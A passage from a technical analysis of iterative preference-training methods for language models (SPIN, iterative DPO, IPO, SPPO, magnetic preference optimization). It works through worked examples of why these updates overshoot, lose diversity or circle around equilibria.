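| 0.5 | −1 | 49.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 55.4% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 68.1% | 66.6% | 65.3% |

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, with a β of 0.1 in rounds 0 to 2 and 5.0 in round 3. With exact updates on that schedule, the first answer would end with a probability of about $10^{-112}$. The error would grow by a factor of 729 over the first three rounds, and round 3 would remove only a fifth of it.

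The effect on variety is just as large. The data distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.67 nats and the initial model has 0.61, so training should make the model slightly more varied. At β = 5, its entropy does rise, to 0.63 after one round. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.12 after one round and practically to zero after two. Training can stop only at a varied distribution, but exactly minimizing the loss at β = 0.1 produces a model that almost always gives one answer after the first round and the other after the second.

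The proof that a mismatched model can improve requires a small β, while the convergence theorem requires a large one. In this example, any β between 1/2 and 2 satisfies both conditions, but 0.1 and 5.0 each satisfy only one.

### Why real training does not follow the recursion

Chen and colleagues' models did not swing between extremes like this, because training never came close to the minimum of the loss. Each round consisted of two passes over the training pairs, with a peak learning rate of at most $5\times10^{-7}$. The recursion describes only what the theorem permits at β = 0.1.

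Small steps behave much better, at least to begin with. At the start of a round, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta_t)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta_t),$$

because the rejected answers are the model's own samples. The gradient of a model's log probability averages to zero over its own samples, since the probabilities always have to add up to one. Only the term for the dataset answers is left. So on average the first step of each round is a step of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which moves towards the data distribution. Once the model has changed, the rejected answers no longer come from the current model, their term stops averaging to zero, and the two methods diverge.

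β also has a different role when the steps are small. The logistic loss gives a pair less weight as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27 when the chosen answer has gained 10 nats relative to the reference model. At β = 5, a gain of 0.2 nats is enough. A low β lets the model keep moving for longer, and whether it overshoots depends on when training stops.

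This makes it difficult to apply Theorem 5.4 to the trained models. If a round reached the minimum at β = 0.1, the theorem would apply, and the model would overshoot. If training stops early, the model may avoid the overshoot, but then the theorem no longer determines where it ends up.

The trained models also differ from the theorem's in their rejected answers. From round 1 onwards, half of these came from the previous generator. If $p_t$ is still the reference model, then close to the data distribution the recursion becomes

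$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\frac{d_t+d_{t-1}}{2\beta}.$$

Averaging over two generators weakens the overshoot because their errors tend to have opposite signs. At β = 0.1, the error grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round instead of 9. Exact updates still need β above 1/2 to converge.

The older samples seem to matter in practice too. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe SPIN's performance as unstable and point out that its official code differs from the published algorithm in exactly this respect. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on UltraChat200k with rejected answers either from the latest model alone or from the latest two. Both versions also had a weak pull towards the original model. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks:

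| Source of rejected answers | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Latest two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

The version with one generator, which is closer to the algorithm in the theorems, made almost no progress after round 0, while the version with two generators improved by about a point. Over half of the final difference comes from GSM8K, where the scores were 18.1 and 21.2. Some of this is probably noise, because the GSM8K scores already differ by 1.1 points in round 0, when there is no earlier model to draw on and the two setups should be identical. The experiment still gives some reason to think that SPIN's reported gains depend on the second generator, which the convergence argument leaves out.

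### One answer per prompt

Both theorems use the full distribution $p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)$, but the dataset contains only one answer to each prompt. If a model fits each prompt separately, its training distribution has all its probability on that answer. The formula in Theorem 5.4 then moves all the model's probability to that answer in one round, whatever the value of β. The model's entropy falls to zero, and it has converged exactly to its training sample.

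In practice, models don't treat prompts separately. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 very similar questions, and 600 of the answers take one approach and 400 another. A model that can't tell the questions apart does best by using the first approach 60% of the time, while one that memorizes each question does best by repeating the answer that came with it, with no variety. The two models differ in how they generalize, and the theorems can't be used to predict which one training produces.

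Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem, and people usually deal with it by making only a few passes over the data, but SPIN makes more. By the end of round 3, each of the 50,000 dataset answers has served as the chosen answer 14 times: twice in round 0 and four times in each of the next three rounds, when every prompt appears in two pairs. The initial model had already trained on the 200,000-dialogue collection those answers come from.

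A SPIN model might lose variety because it overshoots the data distribution or because it is converging to the training sample. Comparing log loss on the training answers with log loss on new answers from the same source would help tell these apart. Memorizing the sample lowers the loss on the training answers but tends to raise it on new ones, whereas overshooting would raise both.

With a finite sample, SPIN also does not stop by itself at the point where the theorem shows that it can. If a model matched the data distribution exactly, its expected gradient would be zero. But it would still be trained on 50,000 particular pairs, and a network with 7 billion parameters can learn which answer in each pair came from the dataset. Learning this lowers the training loss and moves the model away from the data distribution.

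Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that SPIN becomes unstable near convergence for another reason. If the generated answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel, so every model has the same loss and any model is optimal. This is true of a single pair, but the whole objective is flat only if every pair consists of two identical answers. With a 60/40 target, a model that matches the data exactly still produces different answers in 48% of pairs. Those pairs keep the model at the target, because any change that lowers the loss on a pair raises it by at least as much on the same pair with the dataset and generated answers swapped. The objection therefore applies to a target with only one answer per prompt. For a varied target, sampling noise in a finite set of pairs is a more likely source of instability.

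*Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) adapted the method to a model that turns requests in ordinary language into spreadsheet formulas. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but standard SPIN has a single reference answer for each request, so it treats whichever formula is not in the dataset as wrong. The same formula can be the chosen answer in one example and the rejected answer in another, which Xie says creates contradictory gradients that destabilize training.

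In Chen and colleagues' theory, though, these opposing pushes preserve variety. If 60% of the reference formulas for similar requests use SUM and 40% add the cells individually, the pushes balance when the model's formulas have the same split. Xie prefers the more standard formula and wants the model to drop long-winded alternatives, so some narrowing is intended.

Xie's method runs each generated formula and weights its pair according to the result. Formulas that give a wrong result get full weight. Correct formulas that are written differently from the reference get a weight of at most 0.25, which grows as errors become rarer. Formulas that fail to run or that match the reference exactly get zero weight. Xie states that SPIN's guarantee still holds for a suitably redefined target.

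That is only partly true. Giving a pair the same weight in both orders does not change the score gap at which its loss is lowest, so the smaller weight for correct alternatives does not change the target. But formulas that fail get zero weight, so no pair directly lowers their probability. A model could match the data perfectly among formulas that run, produce formulas that fail a tenth of the time, and still be at a minimum of the loss. The guarantee therefore covers only the distribution among formulas that run. The practical effect may be small, because about 96% of the supervised model's formulas already ran before self-play.

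OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat answers used as the target in SPIN's experiments, although Chen and colleagues describe the target distribution as human-generated and expect it to limit the model's performance. A SPIN model that becomes less varied than human writing could therefore still be converging as intended. A test of the theorem has to compare the model's answers with new UltraChat answers.

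### The benchmark plateau

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, for four rounds. They measured progress by the average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face.

| Round | Peak learning rate | β | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | – | – | 58.14 | – |
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
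| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

The gains shrink each round, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. But they also made the model harder to change by cutting the learning rate to a fifth in round 2 and then raising β fifty-fold in round 3. The gains would probably have shrunk under those settings whether or not the model had reached that point. They raised β because they considered the model close to convergence, so the small gain that followed is hardly independent evidence of convergence.

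The drop from 2.66 to 1.32 is more informative, because the learning rate and β were the same in rounds 0 and 1. But diminishing returns are common in training, and they don't show which distribution a model is approaching. Chen and colleagues' results also include a case where the score levelled off while further improvement was still possible. When they continued round 0 for more epochs, the score rose only modestly after the second epoch and never reached the level that round 1 achieved with fresh samples.

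The individual benchmarks also followed different patterns. TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 43.7 to 55.2 by round 1 and then stayed flat. GSM8K was still rising in round 3, when it reached 39.0. MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and Winogrande, which tests commonsense reasoning, both finished slightly below where they started. After round 3, Chen and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the average rose by another 0.89 points. This shows that the benchmark scores still had room to improve, but it isn't evidence for or against SPIN's convergence, because DPO has a different target.

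Even unchanged scores on all six benchmarks would be weak evidence about the distribution of a model's answers. Five of the benchmarks only require the model to rank a fixed set of options, and GSM8K is scored on one attempt per problem, so a model could lose most of its variety without any change in these scores.

Results were less smooth in other runs. Wang and colleagues trained SPIN for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat answers and tested it on ten benchmarks. Starting from Zephyr-7B, the average score went from 38.6 to 40.1, 39.8, 41.1, 40.9 and 40.6. Starting from the original Mistral-7B, it went from 42.5 to 42.6, 42.5, 42.3, 41.3 and 42.3. They were comparing SPIN with their own method, so they had less reason to tune SPIN. Each round used 50,000 generated answers, all from the latest model. Like Alami and colleagues, they saw little steady progress without samples from earlier models.

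In Xie's paper, the model matched the reference formula exactly for 74.9% of requests, 6.7 points more than after supervised training alone. The gains diminished in later rounds, which Xie interprets as convergence. This interpretation has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues', because the schedule again cuts the learning rate fivefold and raises β from 0.1 to 5.0, this time both in the last round.

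### What the likelihoods show

Chen et al. and Alami et al. report benchmark scores but no measure of diversity. Chen et al. do print some sample answers, including some to a prompt that asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's answer refers the user to official statistics, citing a lack of access to the latest data. The initial model's answer is that Horsham was growing faster, based on "the given material", although the prompt contains none.

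The answers from rounds 0, 1 and 2 all open by disclaiming access to current data, as the dataset's answer does, but then make specific claims anyway. By round 2, the model is quoting growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report. It has learned the opening of the dataset's answer but not its caution. One sample per round isn't enough to tell whether the nearly identical openings reflect narrowing or convergence to a dataset in which such questions usually get this reply.

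Wang and colleagues tracked the average log probability that the model gave to the dataset's answers and to the generated ones during each round. The dataset's answers were more probable in round 0, but the generated answers were more probable in rounds 1 and 2. This happened even though SPIN's training was working as designed. In round 1, where they also plotted the rewards, the dataset's answers had higher rewards than the generated ones. For nearly half of the pairs in that round, the dataset's answer had the higher reward but the lower probability.

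Their comparison is closely related to the entropy gap, which is a model's log loss on target answers minus its own entropy. If the same model generates answers at a temperature of 1 and scores them, the gap is positive when the dataset's answers have a lower average log probability than the generated ones.

The complication is that Wang and colleagues scored the answers with the model in training, $p_\theta$, while the generated answers came from the previous round's model, $p_t$. The two are the same only at the start of a round. Fortunately, the later measurements still contain information about the start. The definition of the reward, $r=\beta\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, gives

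$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y')}=\log\frac{p_t(y)}{p_t(y')}+\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

In round 1, the left-hand side was negative on average, and the last term was positive because the dataset's answers had higher rewards. The remaining term, which compares the answers under $p_t$, must therefore have been even more negative. So the model at the start of round 1, which round 0 produced, had a positive entropy gap. The same reasoning applies to round 2 if training raised the rewards of the dataset's answers in that round too, as the loss is designed to do.

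The equation also explains why rewards and probabilities can disagree. The reward measures change relative to $p_t$, so training can keep improving the reward without ever making the dataset's answers the more probable ones. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect of using a reference model, and their method doesn't use one.

A change in answer length alone can produce a gap, because their formula uses the log probability of the whole answer without dividing by the number of tokens. That is the right quantity for testing convergence, since the target is a distribution over whole answers. For example, if dataset answers average 200 tokens at 0.8 nats per token and the model's own answers average 150 tokens at 0.9, the log loss is 160 nats and the entropy is 135. The gap is then 25 nats, even though the model's own answers are less predictable per token than the dataset's. This could matter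 here, since Chen and colleagues observed that answers from later rounds were typically more concise than those from round 0.

Memorization can't explain the positive gap. Wang and colleagues measured the gap on the training answers, so it would probably have been larger on new answers from the same source.

The positive gap shows that these models had not converged to the data distribution, though not that they were less varied than the data.

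If the dataset's answers were already more probable than the model's own at the start of round 0, the supervised model had a negative gap and at least as much entropy as the data. One round of SPIN then turned the gap positive, so the log loss on the dataset's answers must have risen, the model's entropy must have fallen, or both. A rise in log loss would mean that the model gave the dataset's answers less probability than before, despite training on them as the chosen ones. A fall in entropy would mean that its outputs had narrowed, and some narrowing would be appropriate for a model that started with too much variety.

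Wang and colleagues consider it undesirable for generated answers to be more probable than the dataset's, and they count it in their method's favour that the dataset's answers remain more probable in every round. If the model had converged to the data distribution, the two sets of answers would be equally probable on average, since nothing would distinguish them.

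## Why repeated preference updates concentrate probability

In SPIN, the reward in each round reflects the difference between the model and its training data, so it disappears if the two match. The reward in iterative DPO doesn't disappear this way, so a solution that scores higher than another gains probability relative to it in every round, on top of its gains from earlier rounds.

### A moving reference adds up

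Suppose that each round uses the latest model $p_t$ as its reference and reaches the exact optimum of DPO's theory. The next model is then

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\;p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Replacing $p_t$ with the same expression for the round before, and so on back to the initial model $p_0$, adds up the exponents:

$$p_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\right).$$

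With a fixed reward, $T$ rounds give the same result as a single round with β divided by $T$. Four rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.025. The KL penalty in each round applies only to the distance from the previous model, so nothing limits the total distance from the initial one.

As an example, take three answers with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a β of 0.5:

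| Rounds | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0.8) | C (reward 0) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 68.7% | 27.6% | 3.7% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 78.3% | 21.1% | 0.6% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.01% | 0.27 |

If the reference stays at the initial model, the optimum is the same in every round, and the entropy stays at 0.74.

The first round mostly removes the bad answer. After that, nearly all the lost variety comes from B becoming less likely, even though it is almost as good as A. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.5. At β = 0.1, a difference of only 0.05 in reward multiplies the odds by 1.65 per round and by 7.4 over four rounds. A slight bias in a reward model, such as a bias toward longer answers, can therefore grow into a large difference in probability.

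Entropy can rise before it falls. If the same three answers begin at 5%, 15% and 80%, so that the model usually gives the bad one, entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.05 in the first round. It is back at 0.61 after five rounds and keeps falling. Average entropy over a set of prompts can hide these changes, because hard prompts may gain variety while easy ones lose it.

In iterative DPO, exact updates reach the optimum that DPO's theory gives for the stated β in the first round, then move away from it in the second. They eventually converge to a distribution over only the highest-scoring answers. "Convergence" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either distribution. A model that narrows in this way is still following the update correctly.

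In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from the one behind SPIN) analyse a reference that mixes the initial model with the latest one. It is proportional to $p_t^{\alpha}\,p_0^{1-\alpha}$, so α = 0 keeps the initial model and α = 1 uses the latest one. With a fixed reward and α below 1, repeated updates converge to a distribution proportional to $p_0\exp\!\big(r/(\beta(1-\alpha))\big)$. In the three-answer example, α = 0.8 eventually gives the same distribution as five rounds with a fully moving reference, with an entropy of 0.27.

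Their theorems are for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its chance of winning against answers from a sampling distribution. They assume that the answers have a consistent ranking and that a wider gap in rank between two answers never weakens the preference for the higher one. With a fully moving reference, they prove that after some point entropy falls in every round and approaches zero. They show similar behaviour for DPO.

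When the reward is a win rate against the model's own answers, the gap in reward between good answers can also grow from one round to the next, because an improving model produces fewer poor opponents. Suppose answer A beats answer B 70% of the time, A beats a poor answer C 99% of the time, and B beats C 98% of the time. If 80% of the opponents are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the win rates of A and B differ by only 5 percentage points, because both nearly always beat C. If only 10% are C, they differ by 18 points.

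Chen, He and colleagues also simulated the updates for 3,000 rounds, using four responses per prompt and preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. In the 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking, a larger α or a larger step brought the final entropy close to zero. The simulations changed the four responses' probabilities directly, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly a trained network's outputs would become less diverse.

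### Correct answers keep their proportions

A right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. If every correct answer has a reward of 1, the update multiplies all their probabilities by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}/Z_t$. A correct answer that starts out three times as likely as another is still three times as likely after any number of rounds. Wrong answers disappear, leaving the initial model's distribution over correct answers.

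Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, prove that the exact update under standard DPO preserves the relative probabilities of two answers that earn the same reward. They accurately describe this as a failure to correct an existing lack of diversity, because the update makes correct answers neither more nor less varied.

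Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, interpret the same formula differently. They study reinforcement learning with the same KL-penalized objective and prove that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. They call this "reinforcement bias" and count it among the causes of diversity collapse. But proportional gains don't change the ratios between correct answers. If one answer goes from 30% to 60% and another from 10% to 20%, the first is still three times as likely as the second. Their own measure of diversity among correct answers, the sum of the squared probabilities divided by the square of their total, minus one, doesn't change either.

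In practice, diversity can shrink even when the reward scores all valid outputs equally. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. An output earned 1 if it had the right format and 0 otherwise, so exact updates would have preserved the relative probabilities of valid outputs. DPO training still reduced diversity, and did so more when the preference pairs came from the current model throughout training than when they came from a fixed set.

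Their measure divides the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. This ratio tends to fall as more outputs become valid, so part of the measured loss of diversity could come from the increase in valid outputs. Other researchers have also found that correct solutions to maths problems become less varied. If the reward treats correct answers equally, something that the exact update leaves out must cause this narrowing.

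### Chance losses in small samples

A model learns only from the answers it happens to generate. Suppose a method accounts for 5% of a model's correct solutions to some problem. In a sample of ten correct solutions, there is a 60% chance that the method doesn't appear. In a sample of 30, the chance is still 21%.

An idealized calculation shows how such losses build up. Let $s_m$ be the share of method $m$ among correct answers, and suppose that each round draws $N$ correct answers and refits the model so that its new shares equal the shares in the sample. The chance that two random answers use different methods is $D=1-\sum_m s_m^2$. The new share of a method has the same average as the old one but a variance of $s_m(1-s_m)/N$, so the expected sum of squares rises by $(1-\sum_m s_m^2)/N$. Therefore

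$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)D_t.$$

After four rounds, an average of 66% of the initial $D$ remains with ten correct samples per round, 87% with 30, and 32% with four. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations. This loss happens even when no method is better than another, and a method that disappears from the sample can't return.

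Real training can drift more slowly than the formula predicts, because each update moves the model only part of the way towards the sample and because a network shares what it learns between problems. If a model effectively treats 1,000 similar problems as one, ten samples for each amount to 10,000 samples of a single problem, and the drift nearly disappears. The formula is therefore closer to a worst case, in which a model learns each problem separately.

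Random drift does not change any method's expected share, so on its own it would remove different methods on different problems, or in repeated runs with different random seeds. If the same method wins almost everywhere, something else must be favouring it.

Gai and colleagues describe a form of sampling loss that favours common answers. In their setup, the estimated reward is zero for every answer except the correct ones that appear in the sample. They prove that the more probable a correct answer is at the start, the more likely training is to raise its probability. At β = 0.1, the exact update multiplies the probability of each sampled correct answer, relative to any correct answer the sample missed, by about 22,000, so a rare method could almost disappear after one round in which it isn't sampled.

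That calculation treats every answer as unrelated to the others. When solutions are long, almost every sampled one is unique, so a network has to generalize from its samples to similar solutions. How much probability a rare method loses then depends on whether the network treats it as similar to the common one.

### Preferences without noise

The exact update also assumes that the noise in judgements between answers follows the Bradley–Terry model. In the example with three answers, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.8, so a judge prefers A only 55% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the increase in the log odds of A against B equals the log odds that the judge prefers A, $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.2$. With β at 0.5, the log odds of A against B rise by 0.4, which matches the table.

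Training loops with a reward model usually label the higher-scoring answer as chosen every time. If A scores higher than B, the preference for A is then 100%, and its log odds are infinite. No finite change to the model's log odds minimizes the loss, so a perfectly trained model would give B no probability after a single round, whatever the value of β, which affects only how soon the gradient fades.

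*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes an argument Azar and colleagues made when they introduced IPO in 2023: DPO can converge to a model that always gives the same answer because it has no separately trained reward model, which had been an important source of regularization.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that datasets commonly contain only two answers per prompt. If each pair is judged only once, the winner has won every recorded comparison, so even a noisy judge can look certain. A model that fits this record exactly needs an infinite difference in reward between the two answers.

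When a checker compares final answers, preferences between correct and wrong solutions are noiseless. The loss can therefore approach zero however the model splits probability among the correct solutions, and the final split depends on the path that training takes.

Training on sampled preference pairs tends to favour common solutions. Suppose three quarters of the correct samples use method A, one quarter use method B, and the pairs include them in those proportions. A is then the chosen answer three times as often as B and initially gets three times the upward push. If the model can change each method's log probability separately and trains on these pairs indefinitely, the pushes become equal only when the log odds of A against B have risen by $\ln(3)/\beta$. At β = 0.1, that is 11 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 59,000. Training stops long before that point, but even the first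 steps raise the odds of A, whereas the exact update leaves them at three to one.

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. For each pair, the loss is lowest when the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are $1/(2\beta)$ higher than under the reference model. At β = 0.5, that increase is 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by only 2.7 even when the same answer is always preferred.

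*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, not the probability of either. Both answers could become rare while their ratio stayed on target. IPO also doesn't solve the problem of the moving reference, because increases add up across rounds, so 1 nat per round becomes 5 nats after five rounds. Chen, He and colleagues proved their collapse theorem for IPO.

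### Pushing down unlikely tokens

Narrowing can also come from the way a network lowers the probability of a rejected answer. At each position in an answer, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A gradient step of size $s$ that lowers the log probability of token $l$ changes the logits by

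$$\Delta z_l=-s(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i.$$

The other tokens gain in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely token gains most.

Suppose that a model is partway through a word problem and can continue with "multiply" (70%), "split" (25%) or "subtract" (5%). The first two both lead to correct solutions. The rejected solution continued with "subtract", and training pushes that token down with a step of size 1:

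| Next token | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 70.0% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| split | 25.0% | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| subtract | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

In the first step, "multiply" gains more than 10 percentage points, while "subtract" loses only about 4. The rest of that gain comes from "split", even though no training pair marked it as wrong. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

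The effect is weaker when the rejected token is common. If the rejected token "subtract" starts at 62%, and the correct options "multiply" and "split" start at 28% and 10%, the same step raises the probability of both correct options, although the ratio between them still rises from 2.8 to 3.4. The effect should therefore be worse in later rounds, when mistakes are rare. Pang and colleagues also used a higher sampling temperature in their last two rounds, which probably gave them rejected answers that were less likely under the model's ordinary distribution.

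The chosen answer doesn't necessarily offset this. At the first token where the two answers differ, DPO raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, and the changes to all the other logits cancel. After that, the preceding text differs, so DPO raises the chosen tokens in one context and lowers the rejected tokens in another, and nothing cancels directly. Whether this reduces variety in correct solutions depends on how often they pass through contexts similar to those in rejected ones. That can't be determined from the formula alone and has to be measured on trained networks.

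DPO can also lower the probability of chosen answers when the model can't set the probability of every answer separately. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which fitting the pairs produces wrong reward estimates for answers outside the dataset, and probability moves to those answers from both the chosen and the rejected ones. Adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't fix this example, so Pang and colleagues' extra term for the chosen solution may help in practice without ruling out the problem.

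### Self-play towards an equilibrium

In a preference game, a win rate takes the place of the reward. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, seeks the game's Nash equilibrium, which no other distribution beats more than half the time, with the update

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ p_t\mid x)\big),$$

where $P(y\succ p_t\mid x)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats a random answer from the current model, and η is the step size. This is the DPO optimum with the win rate as the reward and 1/η in place of β. The reference moves every round. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, classes SPPO as a special case of learning a Nash equilibrium in which the model serves as its own reference.

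In practice, Wu and colleagues generate five answers per prompt and estimate their win rates with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model. They keep the best and worst answers, then train the model with a squared loss that moves log(new probability / old probability) for each kept answer towards η × (win rate − 1/2).

If one answer beats every other answer more than half the time, the only equilibrium is to give that answer every time, so a model that loses all its variety has converged as intended. An equilibrium has to mix several answers only if preferences contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Cycles can occur when judges weigh several qualities against each other or when people disagree. In their HelpSteer simulations, Chen, He and colleagues had 118 cases with a cycle and 4,924 with a strongly consistent ranking. They built those preferences by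 choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses, so the proportion may differ for other judges.

Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem covers the average of the models from all $T$ rounds rather than each individual model, and this distinction matters for cycles. If η is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Sampling from the average means keeping every model and choosing one at random for each answer. Wu and colleagues instead evaluated each round's model separately, and they ran three rounds with η at 1,000.

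The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the models they tested, and it would be very weak after three rounds even if it did. The standard analysis of this update assumes $K$ equally likely answers at the start and the best step size. It shows that after $T$ rounds, no opponent's win rate against the average policy can exceed 50% by more than $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$. With $T=3$ and five or more possible answers, this limit is above 50 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. At η = 1,000, an exact update would multiply the odds between two answers by about 22,000 for each percentage point of difference in their win rates, though Wu and colleagues' training presumably changes the odds far less.

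A game of rock, paper, scissors shows how the average and the last model can differ. A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, so the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, with an entropy of 1.099 nats. The model starts at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and η is 4:

| Round | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.040 | 63% |
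| 1 | 47.0% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 1.000 | 66% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 10.5% | 64.6% | 0.865 | 70% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 0.737 | 83% |

C gains first because it beats the most common answer, A. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and it takes the lead in round 4. The model spirals outward from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by about 1.53. With a smaller step, the distance still grows, but more slowly, by a factor of 1.0004 per round at η = 0.1. Chen, He and colleagues prove the same instability for IPO with a fully moving reference.

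The average of the four distributions in the table has an entropy of 1.014, which is much closer to the equilibrium's 1.099 than the last model's 0.737 is. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the average converges at a step size this large.

In the same example, every model beats its predecessor, with win rates of 53%, 57% and 57%. Wu and colleagues found that newer models also beat older ones under SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, with PairRM as the judge. This pattern can appear whether models are moving towards an equilibrium or away from one. Searching for the strongest opponent to each model would be a more useful test, because that opponent's win rate rises from 63% to 83% in the example.

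In SPPO, the distance between an answer's win rate and one half determines how far its probability should move. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), addresses another weakness by adjusting this margin according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

### Guarantees for the last model

Adding a pull towards a fixed reference can stop the circling. For the example game, with a uniform reference and all opponents drawn from the latest model, Chen, He and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the last model converges from any starting point if the step size η is below about 2.3. The equilibrium is unstable at η = 4, even with that reference.

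Tang and colleagues add a pull toward the reference model to SPPO because, after several rounds, the model can be so far from its starting point that a small judge like PairRM may no longer be accurate. The pull also changes the target of training, generally to a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium of the original game.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* keeps the original target by moving the reference in stages. Within a stage, the model feels two pulls, one towards its previous step and one towards a fixed reference called the magnet. Training continues until the model is close to the equilibrium of this modified game. The result becomes the magnet for the next stage. If τ is the strength of the pull towards the magnet $m$, the end of a stage satisfies

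$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;m(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ p\mid x)/\tau\big).$$

This looks almost the same as SPPO's update, but it uses win rates against the new model $p$ instead of the old one. In the example, SPPO raises C because C does well against the old model, even if the new model gives C so often that C has become a poor choice. The staged method keeps adjusting until the win rates it uses are those against the model it ends up with.

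With τ at 1/4, the reward has the same weight as in the SPPO example. From the same starting point, three complete stages raise the entropy from 1.040 to 1.075, 1.088 and then 1.094, approaching the equilibrium value of 1.099. Near the equilibrium, each stage multiplies the distance to it by about 0.65, the reciprocal of SPPO's factor of 1.53.

The proof requires the game to be monotone, which preference games of this kind are when the model can choose any distribution over answers. It also requires the win rates to change smoothly with the model, and the step size to be at most $\tau/L^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the win rates change. The magnet should move only after the current stage has come close enough to its own equilibrium, because resetting it after every step would bring back the circling.

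*Magnetic Preference Optimization* reports that it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium, so its practical version resets the magnet after a set number of steps. This version also trains one model against earlier copies of itself, whereas the theory updates two players at once. The experiments ran for three rounds on Gemma 2B, whose safety scores improved in each round, and four on Llama 3 8B, whose average benchmark score rose from 33.2 to 34.0. Neither result shows how far the final model was from an equilibrium or how varied its answers were.

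The equilibrium of such a game isn't unique when answers tie, although the paper states that it is. If the judge only distinguishes right from wrong, every distribution over correct answers is an equilibrium, because none of these distributions can lose more than half the time. Exact updates would keep the correct answers in their starting proportions here too. But a model that had only one correct method left would also be at an equilibrium, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't by itself preserve the variety of correct answers.

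## Diversity over rounds of iterative DPO on maths problems

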